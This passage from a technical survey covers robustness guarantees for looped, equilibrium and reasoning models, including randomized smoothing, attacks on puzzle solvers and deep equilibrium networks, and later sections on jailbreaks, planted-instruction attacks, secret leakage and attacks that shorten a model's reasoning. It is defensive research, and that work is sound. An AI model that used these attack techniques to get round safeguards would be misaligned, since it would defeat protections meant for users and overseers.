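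A contraction can also break the tie if its block is biased toward one digit or if the model adds random numbers to the input. Each random draw then has a unique fixed point, and different draws can lead to different solutions.

Benchmarks often hide this difficulty by accepting only one answer. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the puzzle solver TRM (Tiny Recursive Model), notes that many questions have several answers and that TRM learns to give just one. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that TRM sometimes finds a valid path through a maze but gets no credit because it differs from the reference path. Huang, Geng and Kolter therefore built Maze-Unique, a set of mazes with only one shortest path each, in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026).

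### What a simple block can express

A trivial loop can represent any function F. The update z⁺ = (1 − η)z + ηF(x), with η between 0 and 1, is a contraction, and its fixed point is F(x). But all the work is in computing F. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, ask what a loop can represent when its block is less sensitive to the input than F is. They call a block f(z, x) regular on a bounded set of inputs if it meets two conditions:

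- For each state z, f is Lipschitz in x, with a constant that grows at most linearly with ‖z‖.
- For each input x, f is a contraction in z with a factor μ(x) below 1, and μ varies continuously with x.

A map is locally Lipschitz if every input has a neighbourhood on which the map has a finite Lipschitz constant. Liu and colleagues prove that the map from a regular block's input to its fixed point is locally Lipschitz, and that every locally Lipschitz map arises from some regular block in this way.

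Their example is 1/x for x between 0 and 1. The block z⁺ = z − η(xz − 1) contains no division, and its fixed point is 1/x. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − ηx. For η = 0.5 and a start from zero, the state at x = 0.01 develops as follows:

| Rounds | State at x = 0.01 | Slope with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | −11 |
| 100 | 39.4 | −898 |
| 1,000 | 99.3 | −9,599 |
| Fixed point | 100 | −10,000 |

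A μ close to 1 makes the loop's steep slope possible but also slows convergence. At the fixed point, the block's sensitivity to the input, B, is 50 and μ is 0.995, so the earlier bound B/(1 − μ) is exactly 10,000. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 460 rounds.

The general theorem has weaker implications for practical models than the example suggests. Its proof uses the trivial loop again, with a step size η that shrinks where F is steep. The resulting block changes slowly with x but still contains F, so the theorem doesn't show that a small network can compute the block or that training would find it.

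Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly trained models react to changes in their inputs. In a model that sharpens blurred photographs, the largest ratio of output change to input change rose from 0.14 after one round to about 5. In a model of fluid flow, it rose from 23 to 367 over 50 rounds, while the prediction error fell. They also ran Huginn on 200 pairs of prompts that differed by only one or two words. By number of edited characters, the answers differed 29 times as much as the prompts after two rounds and 53 times as much after 16. This result is weaker evidence, because a harmless rewording counts as much as a change of meaning.

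They conclude that designers should not impose a global Lipschitz bound, because it limits what the model can express. Gokhale and colleagues cite this work as their reason for letting the weights depend on the input. The argument is convincing for fluid flow, where an accurate model has to change as quickly as the true solution. It is weaker for a classifier, which only has to put each input on the correct side of the decision boundary. The parity example shows that a decision can depend on every symbol without requiring a steep score.

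A locally Lipschitz map may also have no useful certificate. For example, the theorem covers the score sin(1/x) for positive x, where the sign of the score gives the decision. At x = 1/(100.5π), or about 0.0032, the score is at its maximum of 1 and the slope is 0, but the sign changes only 0.000016 away. A certificate needs one constant that holds on a ball of known size, whereas the theorem guarantees only that each input has some neighbourhood on which some constant holds.

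### Learning algorithms with a contracting block

In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) tried to build contraction into a model that learns algorithms. They started with deep thinking networks, a family of re-read loops made of convolutions, which researchers train on small problems and run for more rounds on larger ones. Training often failed, and the state could grow until the numbers overflowed. Bear and colleagues normalised the convolutions in the loop and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, aiming for a contraction factor just below 1.

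In the prefix-sum task, a network receives a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Changing the first bit flips every answer. Bear and colleagues trained 30 constrained and 30 unconstrained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. Accuracy exceeded 90% for 28 of the constrained networks and two of the unconstrained ones. On chess puzzles, the constrained networks did about as well as the unconstrained ones. In some cases, they needed only a thousandth as many parameters as earlier models.

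The contractive networks did worse on the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find a short round trip through a set of cities. For 30 cities with random symmetric distances, their average trip had length 6.02, compared with 15 for a random trip and 3.50 for always going to the nearest unvisited city. Contraction may not be the cause, because the convolutions give the network only a local view of the distances, and the unconstrained version failed to learn the task at all.

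A factor q close to 1 is important when information has to travel far. Suppose each round passes information along by at most four positions, and the loop starts from the old fixed point after the first of 512 bits is changed. After 127 rounds, the change has not reached the last position, so the state there is unchanged. But the whole state is already within q¹²⁷ · √2B/(1 − q) of the new fixed point, so the last position can end up no further than this from its old state. With B = 1, this limit is 0.00002 at q = 0.9, which leaves almost nothing from which to compute the correct bit. At q = 0.99 it is 39, which is no real restriction. Attention avoids this problem because it connects distant positions in a single round.

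The results of Bear and colleagues are promising, but they don't come from provably stable loops. They divide each convolution's weights by the norm of those weights arranged as a matrix, which can be smaller than the norm of the convolution itself. For example, three weights of 0.577 have norm 1 as a matrix, but the convolution multiplies a constant signal by 1.73. Bear and colleagues accordingly call their constant approximate. They also don't limit the connection that supplies the input, so B is unbounded and there is no robustness certificate.

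*Countercurrent Multiplier Networks* (2026) gives a clearer case of lost accuracy, though in a small and unusual model. The model explained 69.7% of the variance in its target with a contraction constraint and 90.8% without one. Training the constrained model raised its measured contraction factor from 0.882 to 0.982, close to the limit, and it then needed hundreds of solver steps. With only 32 steps, it explained 55.9% of the variance.

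### Wrong fixed points in puzzle solvers

Puzzle solvers without a proof that their fixed point is unique often learn fixed points that are stable but wrong. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a re-read loop that solves 55.0% of the hard Sudokus in the Sudoku-Extreme collection. On some puzzles, its state settled on a wrong grid and stayed there. On others, it stayed near a wrong grid for many rounds before jumping to the solution. In the example they mapped, two fixed points attracted the state, one correct and one wrong, and the starting state determined which one it reached. The wrong one was a shallow local minimum in the number of broken Sudoku rules, so small changes to the grid would not have reduced that number.

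HRM also failed to stay at correct answers. On Sudokus missing just one row or one cell, it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once the answer is right. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this failure and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then raised accuracy to 96.9% by relabelling the digits of each puzzle in several ways, running several saved versions of the model, and taking a majority vote among the runs that halted.

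Huang and colleagues trained their model, EqR, with random starting states and added noise so that the correct fixed point would attract more states. At test time, EqR runs from several random starts and favors the runs that have converged best. It solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary 64-layer network. On Maze-Unique it reached 93.0%, compared with 44.9% for TRM.

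Good convergence doesn't always indicate a correct answer. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on Sudoku-Extreme, the Maze-Hard mazes, and grid puzzles in which the solver shades cells. The models had to choose their final answer without checking it against the rules. PTRM, from *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), adds noise to TRM's state during the run. ICS is Shi and colleagues' own method.

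| Method | Sudoku | Maze | Nurikabe | Tapa | Heyawake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 86.0% | 91.6% | 83.8% | 72.8% | 86.4% |
| PTRM | 98.3% | 91.8% | 84.9% | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| EqR | 98.8% | 87.4% | 57.7% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Attractor Models | 94.8% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 78.1% | 92.2% |
| ICS | 99.7% | 99.1% | 88.4% | 86.7% | 94.5% |

EqR's advantage on Sudoku doesn't carry over to the shading puzzles. It solved only 26.7% of the Tapa puzzles even when a checker picked out any correct answer among its runs, so most of its runs never reached a solution. For Attractor Models on mazes, a checker raised the score from 53.6% to 80.7%, so the model often found the right path but returned a different one. Shi and colleagues trained the rival models themselves, so tuning may explain part of the differences. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad had reported 93.1% for Attractor Models on Maze-Hard.

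In Shi and colleagues' tests on puzzles where TRM had settled on a wrong answer, adding random noise to the settled state recovered none of the solutions, at any strength they tried. Adding noise to the starting state recovered substantially more. ICS instead changes the puzzle, either by writing a tentative digit into an empty cell or by restating the puzzle in an equivalent form, and then restarts the model. In one example, a tentative digit raised the relative residual at the wrong fixed point from 0.0000002 to 0.225, so the old state was no longer close to a fixed point.

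Shi and colleagues give computer-assisted proofs of this effect in models for 4 by 4 Sudokus. As they gradually changed the vectors that represent the input, the wrong stable fixed point merged with an unstable one and both vanished, as in the earlier tanh example. A correct fixed point could vanish in the same way, so a certificate for such a model would have to prove that the correct fixed point persists throughout the ball.

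### Search around a unique fixed point

A contraction has only one fixed point, which can still be wrong. Restarting the loop or adding noise to its state, as PTRM does, would not correct the error. Changing the input would still work, because each altered puzzle has its own fixed point. An outer program could record the tentative digits it has tried, which would supply the memory that the contraction lacks. Certifying the whole procedure would require verifying every run the program might start and the rule that selects the final answer.

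Newer puzzle solvers come closer to this design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists a Contraction Mapping Model that enforces convergence to a stable equilibrium. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) tested a Sudoku model from eight starting states on each of 32 puzzles. When the researchers set the strength of the input connection above 0.8, all eight runs ended in the same state on every puzzle. The strength learned in training was 0.47, so this result doesn't show that the model solves puzzles well at strengths where its final state is unique.

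There seems to be no published test of a solver for hard puzzles that has both a proved contraction factor and a proved bound on its sensitivity to the input, although the components for such a solver exist. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) constructs recurrent networks that have both properties for every choice of weights, but tests them on control problems and image classification. If such a network received the same puzzle at every step, it would settle on a single state. Comparing its score with that of an unconstrained network of the same size would show how much the guarantees reduce performance.

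## Tests and guarantees that do not use the model's internal structure

The certificates described so far depend on facts about the repeated block, such as a monotonicity margin, a contraction factor or a set that the block maps into itself. Nobody has proved such facts for a large trained loop. Randomized smoothing doesn't need them and works for any kind of model, because it only runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and counts the answers. Its guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to the majority vote, not to the original model.

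### A radius from a vote

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input and returns the class that f is most likely to output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, consider an input where the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B. They prove that g returns the same class after any change of ℓ2 size below

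R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If only p_A is known, p_B can be as large as 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst-case classifier. Moving the input by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top class probability p_A before the move, the one whose top-class probability falls most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, that probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stays above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because f could be this classifier, p_A alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

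Smoothing in effect creates the Lipschitz bound that the model lacks. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that if p(x) is the probability of a class under noise around x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. With two classes and Φ⁻¹(p(x)) as the score, the margin rule again gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The theorem allows f to be deterministic or random, so the model can stop before it converges, have several fixed points, start from a random state or use a halting rule. For example, the earlier loop z⁺ = 0.5z + x stopped once a step was at most 0.5 long, and its score jumped at x = 1. Its decision is positive exactly when x is above 1. At x = 1.1 with σ = 0.1, 84% of noisy copies give a positive decision, so R is 0.1, which is the exact distance to the jump.

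For a neural network, the certifier has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy runs to guess the top class and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, with a 0.1% chance of error. The certifier abstains if the bound is ½ or lower. When 9,000 of 10,000 runs agree, the bound is about 0.89, which lowers the radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.61. Even if all runs agree, the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ with 10,000 runs or 3.8σ with 100,000.

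More noise allows a larger radius, but the model has to classify the noisier inputs correctly, which usually requires training on noisy data. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, a smoothed 50-layer network had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached 22.4% at a radius of 1. But LipNeXt's certificates are certain and take a single pass, while each smoothing certificate took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction can use fewer runs. With 100, it took 0.15 seconds, and the program abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving inputs, within the certified radius, to points where the vote is nearly tied.

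### Noise samples times iterations

Smoothing an iterative model multiplies the computation by the number of rounds. With 10,000 noisy copies of an input and 50 rounds for each, one certificate takes 500,000 evaluations of the model's repeated block. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply smoothing to equilibrium networks. It used MDEQ, a multiscale image model with no guarantee that a fixed point exists. Certifying one image took 12.9 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 88.3 seconds on ImageNet.

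Serialized random smoothing saves time by starting the solve for each noisy copy of an image from the solution for the previous copy. The copies' fixed points tend to be close together because they all come from the same image. If a solve normally takes 50 rounds and the previous solution is as good as the state after round 45, only five rounds remain.

However, the confidence bound assumes independent votes, and if the solver starts from the previous solution, each vote may depend on the one before. In the extreme case, a solver that leaves its starting state unchanged would repeat the first vote 10,000 times, and a unanimous result would be no more informative than a single run.

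Gao and colleagues correct for this by rechecking a random subset of the noisy copies with full solves that start from zero. They count how many of the rechecked copies that had voted for the top class still do, which gives an upper confidence bound p_m on the share of top-class votes that a full solve would change. They then remove that share from the top-class count before computing the radius. With high probability, the reduced count is no higher than the count that independent full solves of the same noisy copies would give. They split the allowed chance of error equally between p_m and the confidence bound used to compute the radius.

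Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 serialized votes go to the top class, and 900 of these are among the rechecked copies. If 891 of the 900 still vote for that class when rechecked, p_m is about 2.6%, and the top-class count falls to about 8,770. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.55, compared with 0.61 for independent votes.

The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii, with σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1 for ImageNet. Accuracy at radius 0 includes every correct prediction on which the certifier did not abstain.

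| Data | Solver steps per noisy copy | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30, from zero | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12% | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5, from zero | 50% | 32% | 15% | 6% | 2.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3, serialized | 66% | 45% | 23% | 11% | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1, serialized | 63% | 45% | 22% | 12% | 1.79 |
| ImageNet | 14, from zero | 45% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 88.33 |
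| ImageNet | 5, from zero | 39% | 33% | 28% | 23% | 31.77 |
| ImageNet | 3, serialized | 44% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 27.48 |
| ImageNet | 1, serialized | 40% | 34% | 32% | 27% | 15.21 |

With three serialized steps, certified accuracy stays within one percentage point of the full solver's at every radius, and certification is five times as fast on CIFAR-10 and three times as fast on ImageNet. A single step gives speed-ups of about seven and six, at a cost of up to five points. (The paper also says that the single step improves robustness on ImageNet, but its own table shows lower accuracy at every radius.)

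Smoothing gives larger certificates than the deterministic methods for equilibrium networks. At a radius of 0.25, the smoothed MDEQ had a certified accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10, while the best LBEN reached 47.2% at the slightly larger radius of 0.28. The equilibrium structure makes little difference, since an ordinary 110-layer network smoothed in the same way came within four points of MDEQ at every radius. Training against attacks helped more, raising a smaller MDEQ's certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22% to 30%.

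A more general way to save time is to replace most of the sampling with calculation. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) do this by working with the distribution of the class probabilities instead of sampling noisy images. They report a nearly tenfold reduction in computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

No one seems to have published a smoothing certificate for a looped transformer, although the theorem would allow one. A certifier could add noise to the vectors that represent the prompt and count how often the model gives each answer. For Huginn at 32 iterations, certifying the choice of a single token with 10,000 noisy prompts would take 1.3 million layer evaluations. To cover replacing one word with another, the certified radius must also exceed the distance between the two words' vectors, and the noise this requires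 affects every word of the prompt.

When a model rereads its prompt in every round, the certifier should draw the noise once per run and supply the same noisy prompt each time. If the certifier drew new noise in each of T rounds, the model could average much of the noise away, but not the attacker's change, which would be the same in every round. The formula's radius would then shrink by a factor of √T, or about 5.7 for 32 rounds.

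Gao and colleagues' shortcut could work for a re-read loop that settles, but not for a carry loop, because starting a carry loop from the previous final state would discard the new noisy prompt. The noise tests on carry loops described earlier resemble smoothing, because the starting state in a carry loop is the embedded prompt. But they used only three noisy answers per noise level, and certifying any radius at 99.9% confidence requires at least ten, even if all of them agree.

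### Why a failed attack can mislead

A successful attack proves that a decision is not robust, but a failed one proves little unless the attack was strong. The standard attack on image classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the model's loss while keeping it inside the ball. For an equilibrium network, the usual gradient formula comes from differentiating the fixed-point equation, so it is correct only if the solver has reached the fixed point.

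For example, let the block be z⁺ = −2z + x, starting from zero. The fixed point is x/3, so the formula gives a slope of 1/3. A program that stops after two rounds returns −x, whose slope is −1. An attack that follows the formula therefore pushes x in the wrong direction, which makes the program look robust.

The same problem appears in trained networks. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang and colleagues adversarially trained an equilibrium network on CIFAR-10 but allowed its solver only eight steps. The residual stayed above 75% of the size of the block's output, so the solver never came close to a fixed point. They then attacked the network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

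| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| Fixed-point gradient formula, 10 attack steps | 79.97% |
| Fixed-point gradient formula, 1,000 attack steps | 80.10% |
| Gradient through a few added solver steps, 10 attack steps | 37.07% |
| Gradient through a few added solver steps, 1,000 attack steps | 36.39% |
| Queries to the model only, no gradient | 5.95% |

Accuracy rises under the first attack, a clear sign that the gradient is wrong. Taking 100 times as many steps doesn't make the attack stronger. The gradient-free attack shows that the network has almost no robustness.

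Running the solver for longer doesn't fully fix the problem. Yang and colleagues also trained a network with 50 solver steps and computed its answer from an early state instead of the final one. This version kept 75.3% accuracy under the standard attack, which targets the final state, but only 12.4% under attacks that used estimated gradients at the intermediate states. They estimated these gradients either by updating a gradient alongside the solver or by backpropagating through a few extra steps from an intermediate state. Averaging all the states gave the best defence for this network, with 39.2% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

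They conclude that equilibrium networks are about as robust as ordinary networks of the same size, and sometimes slightly more so. Their figures support a more cautious reading:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium network | 10 million | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium network | 48 million | 51.70% | 54.09% |
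| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 56.60% | 52.19% |

AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, is stronger than PGD on the ordinary networks but weaker on the equilibrium networks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the estimated gradients. If each network is judged by its lower accuracy under the two attacks, the ordinary networks are slightly more accurate at both sizes. A better attack could lower the equilibrium networks' accuracy further.

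In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern about earlier tests of equilibrium networks. They study a different kind of image classifier, whose layers exchange signals in both directions until the state settles. Attacks on these networks became more successful as the number of time steps increased, until their success levelled off at 70 steps. A test with fewer steps would have made the networks look more robust than they are.

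Looped transformers face a similar problem with truncated backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation stores the states of every round, and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad note that memory can become the limit when looped language models run for many rounds. Developers can save memory by computing gradients through only the last few rounds. This shortcut can be useless for an attack because the prompt in a carry loop enters before the first round, which makes the truncated gradient with respect to the prompt exactly zero.

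When a loop re-reads the prompt every round, the truncated gradient includes only the most recent reads. For example, after two rounds of z⁺ = −2z + x, backpropagating through only the last round gives a slope of 1 with respect to x instead of −1. In a prefix-sum loop that passes information four positions per round, backpropagating through only the last eight rounds misses every bit more than 32 positions from the answer, although flipping any of those bits flips the answer.

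A fair test computes gradients through all the rounds, adds attacks that need no gradients, and repeats them for every number of rounds the model might use. Wang and colleagues' tests of Ouro come close, since they covered all four depths and two of their three attack methods need no gradients. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested strong attacks on eight related models, which reason in hidden states instead of words, and each model lost at least 80% of its performance relative to clean inputs.

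### Reasoning written out in tokens

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text one token at a time. In each iteration, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and usually samples one according to these probabilities. The text grows with each iteration until the model ends it, so no iteration returns its input unchanged and there is no fixed point to certify.

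One changed token can redirect all the later ones. Suppose that a change in the prompt shifts the next-token probabilities by at most η at every step, meaning that no set of tokens gains or loses more than η, as long as the text so far is the same. The random choices in the two runs can then be matched so that both pick the same token with probability at least 1 − η. After L tokens, the texts are still identical with probability at least (1 − η)ᴸ. The probability of any final answer therefore changes by at most

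1 − (1 − η)ᴸ.

If a perturbation shifts each next-token distribution by at most η in total variation, whatever the preceding text, it shifts the distribution over whole texts of n tokens by at most 1 − (1 − η)^n. For η = 0.0001, this bound is 9.5% after 1,000 tokens and 80% after 16,000. An answer with a probability of 75% is therefore guaranteed to remain the most likely one after 1,000 tokens, but not after 16,000. The bound is pessimistic for answers because different chains of reasoning often lead to the same one, so a useful certificate should cover the final answer instead of the whole text.

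A certificate can guarantee that the answer will stay the same if up to a given number of words in the prompt are changed. Smoothing can provide this guarantee, but not with Gaussian noise, which *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains isn't well defined for tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Methods for text hide, delete or replace words at random instead. Suppose each run shows the model only 10 randomly chosen words of a 100-word text. If an attacker replaces three words, all three stay hidden in 72.7% of runs, so the change can affect at most 27.3% of the votes. A label with more than 77.3% of the votes is therefore safe against any three replacements. However, the model has to classify the text from only a tenth of its words.

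Recent work tries to reduce this drawback. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the text at a rate that can vary between inputs. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against word changes such as synonym substitution and uses clustering to filter out noisy copies whose meaning has changed.

For generated answers, a certifier needs a way to decide which texts count as the same answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that labels each response, for example as harmful or harmless, and takes the vote over these labels. Its certificates cover changes to the image but not to the text. Labeling responses would also suit a reasoning model, since its reasoning chains could differ as long as their answers got the same label. But 10,000 noisy runs of 10,000 tokens each would require 100 million tokens per certificate.

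Another kind of certificate bounds the probability of failure. SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. It makes N randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the model on each, and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

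where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies and α is the probability that the attack fails on a single altered copy. For N = 11, the defence holds with probability 98.8% if α = 0.8. If α = 0.4, it holds only 25% of the time, so voting makes the model less safe than a single altered copy would.

The formula is exact, but α depends on the attacker's prompt. The original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, point out that this rarely holds in practice. They allow the attack to succeed with some small probability ε and derive a new bound from measured success rates. This bound is more realistic, but it depends on how well those measurements describe future attacks, so it is weaker than a certificate that covers every prompt within a given number of edits.

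A third line of work certifies the vote for an unchanged prompt. In self-consistency, a model samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. *CITE* (2026) gives statistical guarantees that a particular answer is the model's most likely one, and these remain valid if the user checks after every sample and stops early. It builds on the 2025 Martingale Majority Certificate, which requires a stronger majority condition. CITE's condition can hold for an answer with a probability of 40% if the other 60% is spread over many rare answers.

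These guarantees don't cover changes to the prompt, and a stable vote can still be wrong. If a model has only two candidate answers and gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote over 11 chains is right 25% of the time, by the same calculation as for SmoothLLM. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, majority voting hurts on most hard science problems.

### Whether longer reasoning makes attacks harder

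Long reasoning has no certificate, so the evidence on its robustness comes from attack tests. In the first large study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied how long the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini could think. When the task and rules were unambiguous, as in solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring instructions planted in the text, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased, even without training against those attacks.

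More reasoning also made o1-preview harder for human testers to break, though the improvement was less steady. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break it at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. When the testers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

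Longer reasoning gave little protection when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that could rephrase harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to the rephrased requests, which often no longer clearly violated the model's policy, rather than to a lack of robustness.

Altered images were another exception. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that extra reasoning lowered the success rate of one set of image attacks on OpenAI's model only from 46% to 39%. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can still follow instructions on the attacked input. To test this, they told three image-and-text models to ignore text inside an image, then measured the loss of a gradient-based attack, which is higher when the attack is further from producing the attacker's text.

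| Model's robustness from earlier training | Attacker's loss without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Medium | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| High | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already robust. Similarly, a larger model gained little from extra reasoning until McDonald and colleagues made its image encoder more robust.

More reasoning can make open models more robust or less robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, the share of cases in which QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions rose from about 35% to about 75%, and the share in which it avoided revealing a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to about 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

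The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning text instead of the final answer. In one model, the share of reasoning texts free of the planted instruction's effects fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain that if every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token among L is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. At p = 0.0001, this lower bound rises from about 1% for 100 tokens to about 80% for 16,000. They assume that the risk never disappears, even after the model has recognised the attack. They also stress that harmful text in the reasoning matters only if it serves the attacker's aim, as it can when the text leaks a secret or the model can call outside tools while it reasons.

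Longer reasoning can also make final answers less safe. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. On one set of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded less often as the reasoning got shorter, and least often with reasoning switched off. One sentence in the paper states this relation in reverse. On a second set, the attack success rate fell sharply only when reasoning was extremely short or absent.

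The different results for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 may come from safety training. Zaremba and colleagues say that reasoning can help a model apply its safety rules, but only if the model already knows them and can separate instructions from other text. Running a looped model for more rounds is no more reliable as a defence, since *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that loop depth does not predict robustness.

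Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine frontier reasoning models over several turns. Most held to their answers much better than non-reasoning models, but misleading suggestions swayed all nine. Self-doubt and social conformity accounted for half of the failures. A defence based on the model's confidence, which works for ordinary language models, failed because long reasoning made the models overconfident.

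An attacker may also be able to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini more vulnerable by getting it to think less. The effect was much weaker on o1-preview. A robustness test at one fixed reasoning length doesn't cover this attack, though a monitor can flag unusually short reasoning.
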